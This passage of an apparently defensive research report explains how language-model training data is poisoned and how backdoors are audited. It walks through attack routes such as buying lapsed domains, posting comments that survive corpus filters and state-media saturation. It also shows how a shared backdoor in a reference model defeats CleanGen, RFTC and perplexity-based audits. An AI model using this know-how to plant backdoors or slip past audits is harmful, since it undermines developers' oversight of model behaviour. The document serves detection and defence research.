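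### How exposed the sources were in 2023

Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into widely used datasets. Most of the datasets they studied are image datasets whose publishers release only a list of web addresses, usually with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a web domain lapses, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

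The table shows how much of each dataset was on lapsed domains and how much an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Data on lapsed domains | Share available for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
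| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of its images and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended in 60% of cases.

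An attacker could have affected many models with one purchase of lapsed domains. Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Anyone who had downloaded the same dataset before the purchase would have avoided the poison, so two models trained on "LAION-400M" might differ in whether they had trained on it.

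The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack on CC-3M or LAION-400M, and found none.

After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes. The researchers also added hash checking as an option in the most popular download tool. However, checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because website owners often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

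Hash checks guarantee that everyone receives the file the maintainer first saw, but not that this file was clean. If it was already poisoned, every user gets the same poison.

A Wikipedia snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that editors later remove from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the documents in an English snapshot, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. These estimates don't account for account bans and limits on rapid editing, which would have made such a large attack unlikely. The researchers proposed taking articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that editors had time to correct it. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

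### What gets through the filters

Carlini and colleagues did not follow poisoned text through the cleaning that a web corpus undergoes before training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, with a method called HalfLife. They considered text that an outsider posts in the comment section of someone else's website. HalfLife estimates the chance that such text reaches a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

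P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters).

The team found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive. They replaced real comments in archived copies with short question-and-answer texts that favoured one company over another. They then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text from a web page. Rule-based filters then kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall. The result is

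0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

This estimate is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. It assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments, but in a related count only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would reduce it further, but the team did not test their effect because it posted nothing on real websites. Other developers' filters could also give different results.

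The filters removed most of the planted text, but they would have removed most of those pages anyway. Only 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments, compared with 5.5% with the planted text. Document-level deduplication made no difference, presumably because the rest of each page was unique. The attacker could not use advertisements because their text never appeared in the extracted pages.

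Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Only 1.2% of the passages that paired a trigger with random characters survived. Harmful answers meant to weaken a model's refusals survived in 70.0% of pages, but their trigger survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably destroy a backdoor that depends on an invented word such as *velquarine*, but leave many ordinary false statements in place.

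Different developers' filters also keep different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared two quality classifiers on the same Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 1,000 web domains that contributed most to each classifier's selection, only 368 were the same.

Two models can learn the same backdoor without training on the same poisoned pages, as long as each trains on enough pages that teach the same behaviour. Suppose an attacker publishes 6,300 comments containing the same trigger and response, and about 4,500 survive text extraction, which two developers do in the same way. If each developer's filters independently keep 5.5% of these comments, each corpus contains about 250 of them, but only about 14 are in both. An auditor who compared the two corpora would find little overlap between the poisoned documents, yet both models could learn the backdoor.

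Souly and colleagues got the figure of 250 with poisoned documents far longer than the comments in the HalfLife tests, which averaged 37.5 words. An attacker using comments might need many more than 250.

### Whether both models learn it

Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on poisoned text. The poison had no trigger and consisted of statements that, for example, Citroen makes better cars than Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

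A clean 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions removed most of the effect, reducing the preference to 53.6% and 54.0% for the two poisoned models, compared with 51.3% for a clean model after the same fine-tuning.

Larger models lost more of the effect after fine-tuning. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Two models trained on the same poisoned corpus can therefore behave differently if they differ in size or if only one has gone through post-training. These percentages may not apply to backdoors in commercial models, because the models tested were small and the behaviour was a preference between two companies, not a backdoor with a trigger.

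### Documented cases

The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how a single error can turn up in models from different companies. It may have originated in a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, when software apparently read across two of its columns as if they were one line, according to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*. The term later appeared in published papers. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology found that older models did not produce it but OpenAI's GPT-3 did, and concluded that it probably entered the training data through Common Crawl. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it.

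Nobody planted this term to influence a model, and no trigger was involved. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) calls it a "digital fossil", an error preserved in AI systems. The term probably entered the models through training. Its appearance in the outputs of both companies' models suggests a common source, but this is an inference, because the outputs don't show which documents each company used.

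The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is a deliberate case. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 15 false stories from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

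Later studies suggest that this result came from live web search rather than the same poison in ten models. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in response to narrow questions that reliable news outlets had not covered. They criticized NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding its full list of questions and counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

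*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about the route. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the Latvian parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. The researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

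How often models repeat false claims depends heavily on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested contested topics with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. GDI, which studies online disinformation, again attributes this to live search. Two models can therefore give the same false answer because they found the same page, even if neither learned it in training. An auditor can check this by turning off web access and asking again.

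The Pravda articles could still enter future training data. At least one developer has tried to keep them out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter that removes websites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. A model filtered this way can draw on the same web archive as other models without being trained on these articles.

The best evidence that several models have learned from the same politically controlled text concerns official state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports finding 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. These articles remained after deduplication and quality filtering, so any model trained on the full corpora has trained on them.

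Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, linked state-coordinated media in training data to model outputs. In six studies, they examined this media in open training corpora, ran pretraining experiments and then tested commercial models. They concluded that governments influence models by controlling the media that become training data. Governments control this coverage deliberately, but not necessarily to poison language models, and the effect needs no planted trigger.

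Messing, one of the study's authors, later repeated a memorization test on newer models. The test gives a model the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, which works a little like a trigger, and checks whether the model completes the phrase. The newer models did so substantially more often than those in the original study.

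## Does the audit catch a backdoor that both models have learned?

Based on how they calculate their scores, none of the comparisons described so far should catch a backdoor that both models have learned well. Researchers have tested reference models that carried a different backdoor from the target model, but the published tests don't cover the case where both carry the same one.

Suppose the *velquarine* pages were in both corpora. After the trigger, the target model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.95 and the reference model gives it 0.90. The suspicion score is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06, far below CleanGen's threshold of 20.

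In practice the two probabilities could be even closer. *DualSentinel* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy, which is close to zero when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. The entropy was mostly below 0.01 while a backdoored model wrote its planted text. At that level, the top token has at least 99.8% of the probability among the leading candidates. If both models gave "lighthouse" a probability that high, the score would be between 0.998 and 1.002.

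### A weakly learned backdoor is enough

The audit can miss a backdoor even if the reference model has learned it much less well than the target model. When the target model's probability is 0.95, the score reaches 20 only if the reference model's probability is 0.0475 or less.

| Reference model's probability for "lighthouse" | Suspicion score | Flagged at a threshold of 20 | Flagged at a threshold of 5 |
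|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.04 | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | 9.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.30 | 3.2 | No | No |
| 0.90 | 1.06 | No | No |

A reference model that gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.10 would rarely generate it. An auditor who knew the trigger and typed it into that model would probably see ordinary text and conclude that the model was clean. Yet the model would still keep the audit from detecting the target's backdoor, so an attack can fail on the reference model and still undermine the audit. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but they judged success by the text that the models generated, which can't show whether a failed attack had raised the probability of the planted behaviour.

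Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch the backdoor whenever the reference model's probability was 0.19 or less, which is four times the previous limit. It would also flag more clean words. In an invented example, a hospital's model gives a clean drug name a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.1. The score is 6, so the audit would wrongly flag the name only at the lower threshold.

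In tests by Li and colleagues, who developed CleanGen, lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 reduced the highest attack success rate from 3% to 1% and barely changed average helpfulness. The average MT-bench score for helpfulness was 5.69 at the lower threshold and 5.66 at the higher one. The largest drop was for the two-turn banking attack, from 6.30 to 6.06. A specialist model could lose more helpfulness. In a search of a whole corpus, the lower threshold would also add an unknown number of clean passages for the auditor to read.

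CleanGen would fail at any threshold if both models had fully learned the backdoor. At a threshold of 1.05, it would flag "lighthouse", along with many ordinary words, and take a replacement from the reference model. But that model's most probable word is also "lighthouse", so the planted sentence would still appear.

### Screening examples and comparing behaviour

RFTC, the screen for fine-tuning data, fails in a similar way. It runs the reference model on the stored prompts, and the trigger in the poisoned prompts activates that model's backdoor.

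In the earlier translation example, the planted lighthouse sentence scored 0. A reference model with the same backdoor would add that sentence to its own translation. All four of its word pairs would then match, and the example's score would rise to 67, the same as the ferry sentence's. The threshold is 10, so the example would pass. The clustering stage couldn't correct the mistake, because it receives only the examples the filter marks as suspicious.

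RFTC handles a weakly learned backdoor better than CleanGen does. It uses only the words that the reference model writes, so a probability of 0.10 for "lighthouse" doesn't affect the result if the model writes something else. If the reference model's backdoor works on only some prompts, the share of poisoned examples that RFTC misses should roughly match the share of prompts on which the backdoor works. With 1,000 poisoned examples and a backdoor that works 30% of the time, about 300 would stay in the training set, which could well be enough to implant a backdoor.

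Perplexity differencing ranks the target model's completions by how much worse the reference model predicts them than the target does. In the earlier invented example, the difference was 58.7 for the lighthouse text and 2.2 for the weather text. If the reference model had the same backdoor, its perplexity for the lighthouse text might fall from 60 to 1.4, only 0.1 above the target model's. The weather text would then rank above the lighthouse text.

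The outcome is less certain for this method than for the other two, because it relies on planted text that leaks out without the trigger. Two models with the same backdoor might leak the text after different openings. The reference model would then give the first planted word a low probability but predict the rest easily. One such word has little effect on the perplexity of a long completion. Lowering its probability from 0.9 to 0.0001 raises the perplexity of a 100-token completion by only about 10%.

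Published tests of other comparison tools don't show whether an audit would catch a backdoor that both models share, because they concern behaviour that only one model learned in fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used ten model organisms that had learned their behaviour through narrow fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* made the task harder by mixing up to two parts of pretraining data with each part of fine-tuning data, and still outperformed a rival method. This dilution weakens the behaviour in the target model but doesn't put it in the reference model, as shared poison would.

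### Tests with backdoored reference models

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen with reference models that also had backdoors. They used three attacks from their main experiments: the "pwned!" line in code, the mentions of McDonald's, and the harmful request joined to a banking question. The table shows the attack success rate for each pairing.

| Target model's backdoor | Without CleanGen | Reference with the code backdoor | Reference with the McDonald's backdoor | Reference with the banking backdoor |
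|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 45% | Left out | 0% | 5% |
| McDonald's | 20% | 0% | Left out | 4% |
| Banking | 77% | 0% | 0% | Left out |

The target models remained about as helpful as before, and their MT-bench scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The three planted outputs in this test have nothing in common, although a poster by Li and colleagues describes the attacks on the two models as "related". Learning to add "pwned!" to code should not make a model give "McDonald's" a high probability in an answer about geometry, so that model is as good a reference for the word as a clean one.

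The three empty cells are the ones that matter for shared poison. Li and colleagues left them out because their method assumes that the same attacker has not compromised both models. They list as a limitation that this assumption might not hold.

If the target model served as its own reference, every token would score exactly 1, so CleanGen would replace nothing and the attacks would succeed as often as they did without it. The missing test is still needed to find out what happens when two models have learned the same backdoor separately, and perhaps not equally well.

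Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on RFTC's filter. They planted a backdoor in each of their seven reference models, with the target output "This is a harmful output that simulates an attack by another attacker". With every model, the filter caught the same share of poisoned examples as before. The false positive rate changed for only one, from 15.0% to 15.1%. These results suggest that the reference models rarely produced the planted sentence during the test, so the filter had almost the same answers to work with as before.

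The audit can miss a backdoor in the dataset if the reference model has learned a similar one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method works as long as the two backdoors are "not exactly the same", but by their own formula this condition is too weak. The filter catches a planted sentence only if fewer than 10% of its word pairs appear in the reference model's answer. Suppose the same trigger makes the reference model print "The lighthouse opens at nine", while the planted sentence in the dataset is "The lighthouse opens at noon". Three of the four word pairs match, so the planted sentence scores 75 and passes the filter.

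*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CleanGen using the target model's own version from before fine-tuning as the "clean" reference. The researchers reasoned that if a well-trained reference model were already available, there would be no point in training the target model. This choice is sound for backdoors that arise in fine-tuning, but not for those from pretraining, which both models would have. Pairings of related models are likely with CleanGen because it requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way, and models from one family usually do.

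### Planted outputs that a clean model might also produce

The closest evidence comes from attacks that plant ordinary output. A clean reference model can then give the planted token a fairly high probability even though it hasn't learned the backdoor, which affects the score in the same way as a shared backdoor would.

*Merge Hijacking* (2025) includes such a test. The attack plants a backdoor in one model, which someone then merges with clean models by combining their weights. The researchers ran CleanGen on the merged model with the usual threshold of 20, on three text classification tasks. When the trigger made the model print the unrelated word "merging", CleanGen reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. When the trigger made it give the wrong label, the rate fell only from about 96% to 70–72%.

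A wrong label is one of a few possible answers, so a clean model can easily give it a probability above 0.05, which keeps the score below 20.

CleanGen also lowered accuracy on clean inputs in this test, from 84.8% to 56.8% on one task with the fixed planted word. The researchers had fine-tuned the reference model on a different task, sorting news articles, so it probably disagreed with many correct labels too.

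*CROW* (2024) found a similar weakness with planted refusals, where attacks succeeded up to 67% of the time despite CleanGen. This is probably because clean chat models also refuse some requests, so a refusal is not improbable enough to produce a high score.

These results support the main step in the calculation, that CleanGen misses a planted token if the reference model gives it even a moderate probability. They don't show how often a reference model would do so after training on the same poison as the target model. A brief literature search found no experiment that gave both models the same backdoor or trained them on partly overlapping sets of poisoned examples, although one may exist.

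The result of such an experiment would be hard to predict. Clarke and colleagues found that the clean examples around the poison can determine whether a model learns the backdoor at all. A reference model might therefore train on the same poisoned examples as the audited model without learning the backdoor, and remain useful for the audit. But a few poisoned examples that look harmless individually might also be enough to compromise the reference model.

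### Whether more reference models help

If one reference model might have learned the same backdoor, an auditor could use several reference models and flag a token when any of them gives it a low enough probability. How much this helps depends on whether the models fail independently.

A simplified model shows the effect. Let *c* be the probability that all the reference models share the poison and therefore miss the backdoor. Otherwise, let each one have an independent probability *q* of missing it for some other reason. The probability that all *n* models miss it is

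*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

The table uses invented values of 0.2 for *c* and 0.3 for *q*, and compares them with a panel whose failures are fully independent.

| Reference models | Probability that all miss it | Probability if *c* were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 0.0006% |

Adding a second reference model greatly reduces the risk, but adding a sixth would barely change it, because the risk can't fall below *c*. An auditor who wrongly assumed independence would estimate the risk with five models at 0.24% instead of 20.2%. Each additional model also adds false alarms. If each model independently flagged 1% of clean tokens, five models together would flag 4.9%.

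The formula covers only the cases where all the reference models share the poison or none do. If three of five share it, the other two might still expose it. The value of *c* also depends on which models the auditor picks, so one model trained on very different data can be more useful than several similar ones.

Merging a backdoored model with others that don't share its backdoor can weaken the attack, especially when several are merged in. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged the weights of a backdoored sentiment classifier with those of clean classifiers trained on other collections of reviews. A rare-word attack that had always succeeded still worked between 78% and 99.5% of the time after they merged in one clean model, depending on the model. The rate fell to between 22% and 54% with two clean models and to 13% with three. Even merging five models that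 each had a different backdoor reduced the rate to 17%.

Arora and colleagues attribute this to each backdoor becoming a minority in the merged model. Averaging *n* models shrinks a planted weight change *d* to *d*/*n* if only one model has it, but leaves *d* unchanged if they all do. Arora and colleagues therefore allow the other models to have backdoors, but only "by other patterns". All the classifiers in this experiment started from the same pretrained BERT model, so merging them would not have removed a backdoor learned in pretraining.

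### How independent different models are

Models from different companies make the same ordinary mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

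Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. An auditor who picks the best available models from different companies might therefore get a less independent panel than expected.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so this agreement may not all have been error. Still, the panel formula gives the same result with a *q* of 0.75 and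 a *c* of just under 0.2.

These measurements cover ordinary mistakes and should not be used to estimate *c* for backdoors. Two models can choose the same wrong answer because a question is misleading, but they share a backdoor only if both have learned the same planted pattern. The study does show that using models from several companies is not enough to make their failures independent.

### Agreement as a clue

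If both models have learned the same backdoor, an auditor could look for highly improbable outputs that the two models share. Unrelated models should almost never give the same highly improbable output by chance, so a match might reveal the backdoor.

On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found about 3,100 questions (22%) that both Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these, differing on only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. Agreement this close is strong evidence of a connection, though it doesn't show what the connection is.

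The same reasoning applies to *velquarine*. If clean models give "lighthouse" a probability of 0.00001 after that word, and models from two companies both give it 0.90, they almost certainly learned it from a common source. But an auditor with only those two models doesn't know what probability clean models give, so "lighthouse" looks no more suspicious than "Paris".

A third model without the poison would supply the missing figure. But it would also be the clean reference model that the auditor lacked, and comparing it with the target model would immediately flag "lighthouse". The agreement between the other two models would then add only that the poison probably came from a source both developers had used, which could still help the auditor find the pages responsible faster.

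The auditor could instead look for agreement where a prompt leaves a free choice. Many names would suit a bakery, so it would be odd if two unrelated models were both almost certain of the same one. Pang and colleagues found that entropy fell close to zero only briefly in normal replies, but stayed there while a model wrote planted text. They also note that clean models can be extremely confident about factual questions, so an auditor would have to judge which prompts leave a free choice. The check would also work only if one of those prompts contained the trigger.

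The poisoned documents in a corpus already contain the trigger, but they are mixed with licences, famous quotations and other passages that many models have memorised. If only one token in 10,000 belonged to such a passage, Souly and colleagues' largest corpus would contain 26 million such tokens. Even an error that both models share may be accidental, as "vegetative electron microscopy" was.

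## What can an auditor do without a clean reference model?

An auditor who has no reference model known to be clean can look for one that is less likely to share the target model's poison, or train one on part of the suspect corpus. Some newer tools need no reference model because they examine only the target model.

### Choosing a more independent reference

A model trained only on text collected in 2019 can't have learned from pages first published in 2024, so older text is the simplest protection against recent poison. An existing older model can serve the same purpose. The "vegetative electron microscopy" error shows how this could work, since models older than GPT-3 did not produce the term.

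An auditor who uses an older model as the reference has to guess when the poison appeared, and a guess that is too late leaves the poison in the reference's training data. The relevant date is the day the crawler collected the page, because an attacker can put any date on the page itself. Older models also raise more false alarms, because their training data lacks the names of newer medicines, companies and people. These false alarms would be concentrated in the newest text, where recent poison would also be.

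Training the reference model on licensed or curated text excludes most pages that anyone can publish. But a licence doesn't establish who wrote every line of a text, and a newspaper's archive may include readers' comments. A curated collection that contains Wikipedia also shares a source with the training data of most other models. If the auditor leaves out everything that outsiders can edit, the remaining books and journals will differ so much from forum posts and product pages that the reference model will assign low probability to much ordinary web text.

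The auditor can also test whether a candidate reference was trained on the same documents as the target. If both corpora are public, a program can compare them directly. Otherwise, the auditor can give the candidate the first half of a distinctive passage and see whether it produces the rest, as Messing did with state media.

It is hard to know which passages to test. A random sample of 10,000 documents from Souly and colleagues' largest corpus would have a 1.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. A model that can't complete a passage may still have learned something from it, and even a weakly learned backdoor can hide the target's backdoor from the suspicion score. Finding many shared documents is a good reason to reject a reference, but rejecting every such reference would rule out most models trained on Common Crawl.

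### How clean a trusted sample has to be

If no outside source is safe, the auditor could try to pick clean examples out of the suspect data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, studied how hard this is for images. They first added some bad examples to the small trusted sample that each of five defences relies on.

| Defence | Bad examples in the trusted sample | Measure | Clean sample | Contaminated sample |
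|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Ability to tell poisoned models from clean ones (chance is 50%) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy despite wrong labels | 91.18% | 81.84% |

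A single poisoned image made the first defence useless. The results show that a method can depend on its trusted data far more than its published scores suggest. However, these defences are not cross-model audits, and one bad document would hardly affect a language model trained on millions of documents.

Human inspection was not reliable either. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, but more than 86% when the attacker had changed only the pictures. Marking images at random would have missed about 90%. Existing automatic filters often chose a less clean subset than random selection did.

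META-SIFT, their own method, relies on much the same idea as a cross-model audit, that a model trained on clean images should make large errors on poisoned ones. It therefore looks for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one side makes the largest errors on the other. There are far too many possible splits to try them all, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights as the model trains. It combines the results of several runs and keeps the highest-weighted images in each class. The subsets it chose were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks.

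META-SIFT relies on class labels, which web pages lack, and assumes that most of the data is clean. It also has to find much less clean data than an auditor of language models would. A defence for images may need only 1,000 clean examples, whereas a reference model with a billion parameters, trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 12 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

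The reference model may not have to be perfectly clean. An auditor could train it on a small random sample of the suspect corpus, which may contain too little poison to compromise the model. For example, a random sample of 12 million documents from Souly and colleagues' largest corpus would contain about 19 of the 250 poisoned ones, and in their tests 100 were too few to plant a backdoor.

### Splitting the suspect corpus

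An auditor can apply this idea to the whole corpus:

1. Assign each document at random to one of several parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Score every document with the models that did not train on it, and compare their probabilities with those of the target model, which trained on everything.

Suppose an attacker has planted 500 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. The table shows what each model would train on. The last column gives the model size suited to that amount of text, at 20 tokens per parameter.

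| Number of parts | Poisoned documents per part (average) | Share of the data per model | Tokens per model | Suitable model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100% | 260 billion | 13 billion parameters |
| 2 | 250 | 50% | 130 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 5 | 100 | 20% | 52 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 10 | 50 | 10% | 26 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 5.2 billion | 260 million |

If an auditor splits a dataset containing 500 poisoned documents evenly into two parts and trains a model on each, both models could learn the backdoor, since each would train on 250 poisoned documents. With 50 parts, each model would train on only 10 poisoned documents, but also on only 2% of the data.

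The 250-document count may not apply here. It comes from tests of one easily learned behaviour, printing gibberish, in models with at least 600 million parameters. The models in the 50-part split would be less than half that size. The study also doesn't show whether 10 documents would raise the probability of the planted words enough to spoil a comparison.

Computing power is not the main obstacle. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so each model in the 50-part split takes about 1/2,500 as much compute to train as the 13-billion-parameter model, and all 50 together take about 2% as much. Running 49 of them on a document takes about as much compute as running the large model on it once.

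The larger problem is that small models trained on little data miss much ordinary knowledge. If 500 clean documents mention a particular village, each part gets about 10 of them. The target model may learn the village's name while the small models don't, so the audit flags the village along with the lighthouse. When the data is split this way, the audit flags anything that takes many documents to learn, whether or not someone planted it.

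An attacker can also respond by planting more poisoned documents. Leaving 250 in each of 50 parts would take 12,500. The auditor could make this harder by keeping each website's pages together in one part. Poison from a single site would then reach only one model, and the auditor could use the other 49 to expose it. This would not help against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of sites.

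### A guarantee from voting

Splitting the training data can also limit the effect of poisoned examples that nobody finds. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains a separate image classifier on each part and has the classifiers vote on every new image. A fixed formula assigns each training example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

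If the winning label has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the result is certain to stay the same as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than

*r* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) ÷ 2, rounded down,

training examples. The division by two reflects the fact that a changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. (Ties go to the label with the lower number, which can reduce *r* by one.)

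Suppose 35 of 50 classifiers label an image "stop sign", 12 label it "speed limit" and 3 choose other labels. The lead is 23 votes, so *r* is 11. If 11 poisoned examples land in 11 different parts and each one switches a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", "stop sign" still wins by 24 to 23. A twelfth could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

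The guarantee needs no clean reference model and makes no assumption about what the poison looks like. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't change the prediction of a system trained without the poison.

Accuracy falls as the parts get smaller. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes.

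| Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed examples that at least half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote is wrong on more than half |

Handwritten digits are much easier to learn. With 1,200 parts of about 50 digits each, the vote was still 95.9% accurate, and at least half of the test images could withstand 448 changes.

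Levine and Feizi also tried letting every classifier learn general visual features from the whole training set without its labels. With 50 parts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 90.9%, but it protects only against changed labels because it assumes the images are clean. It doesn't help with pretraining data, because the planted text would be in the data that every model shares.

The guarantee covers at most half as many planted documents as there are parts. Protecting against 500 planted documents would therefore require at least 1,000 parts and a nearly unanimous vote. With 1,000 parts, each would hold 260 million tokens of the 260-billion-token corpus, enough to train a model of only 13 million parameters. Large majorities would be even rarer in open-ended writing, because many words can reasonably come next.

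*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned ones in a dataset of *N*. If so, there may be little room for further improvement, because voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence as long as the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

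### Grouping examples that help each other

Random splits of the training data leave poisoned and clean examples mixed together. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) describes a method meant to separate them. The method assumes that training on clean images doesn't help a model predict the labels of poisoned ones, and vice versa.

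The method trains a model on a sample of the dataset, keeps the examples that the model predicts best, and repeats this on the smaller set. The remaining examples should be either all clean or all poisoned. The method sets them aside as a group and repeats the process on the rest of the dataset. Finally, it trains a new model on each group, and each model votes for every group on which it gets more than half the labels right. Each vote is weighted by the size of the group that the model was trained on, and the method keeps only groups supported by more than half of the data. It therefore needs most of the examples to be clean, but it doesn't need a clean reference.

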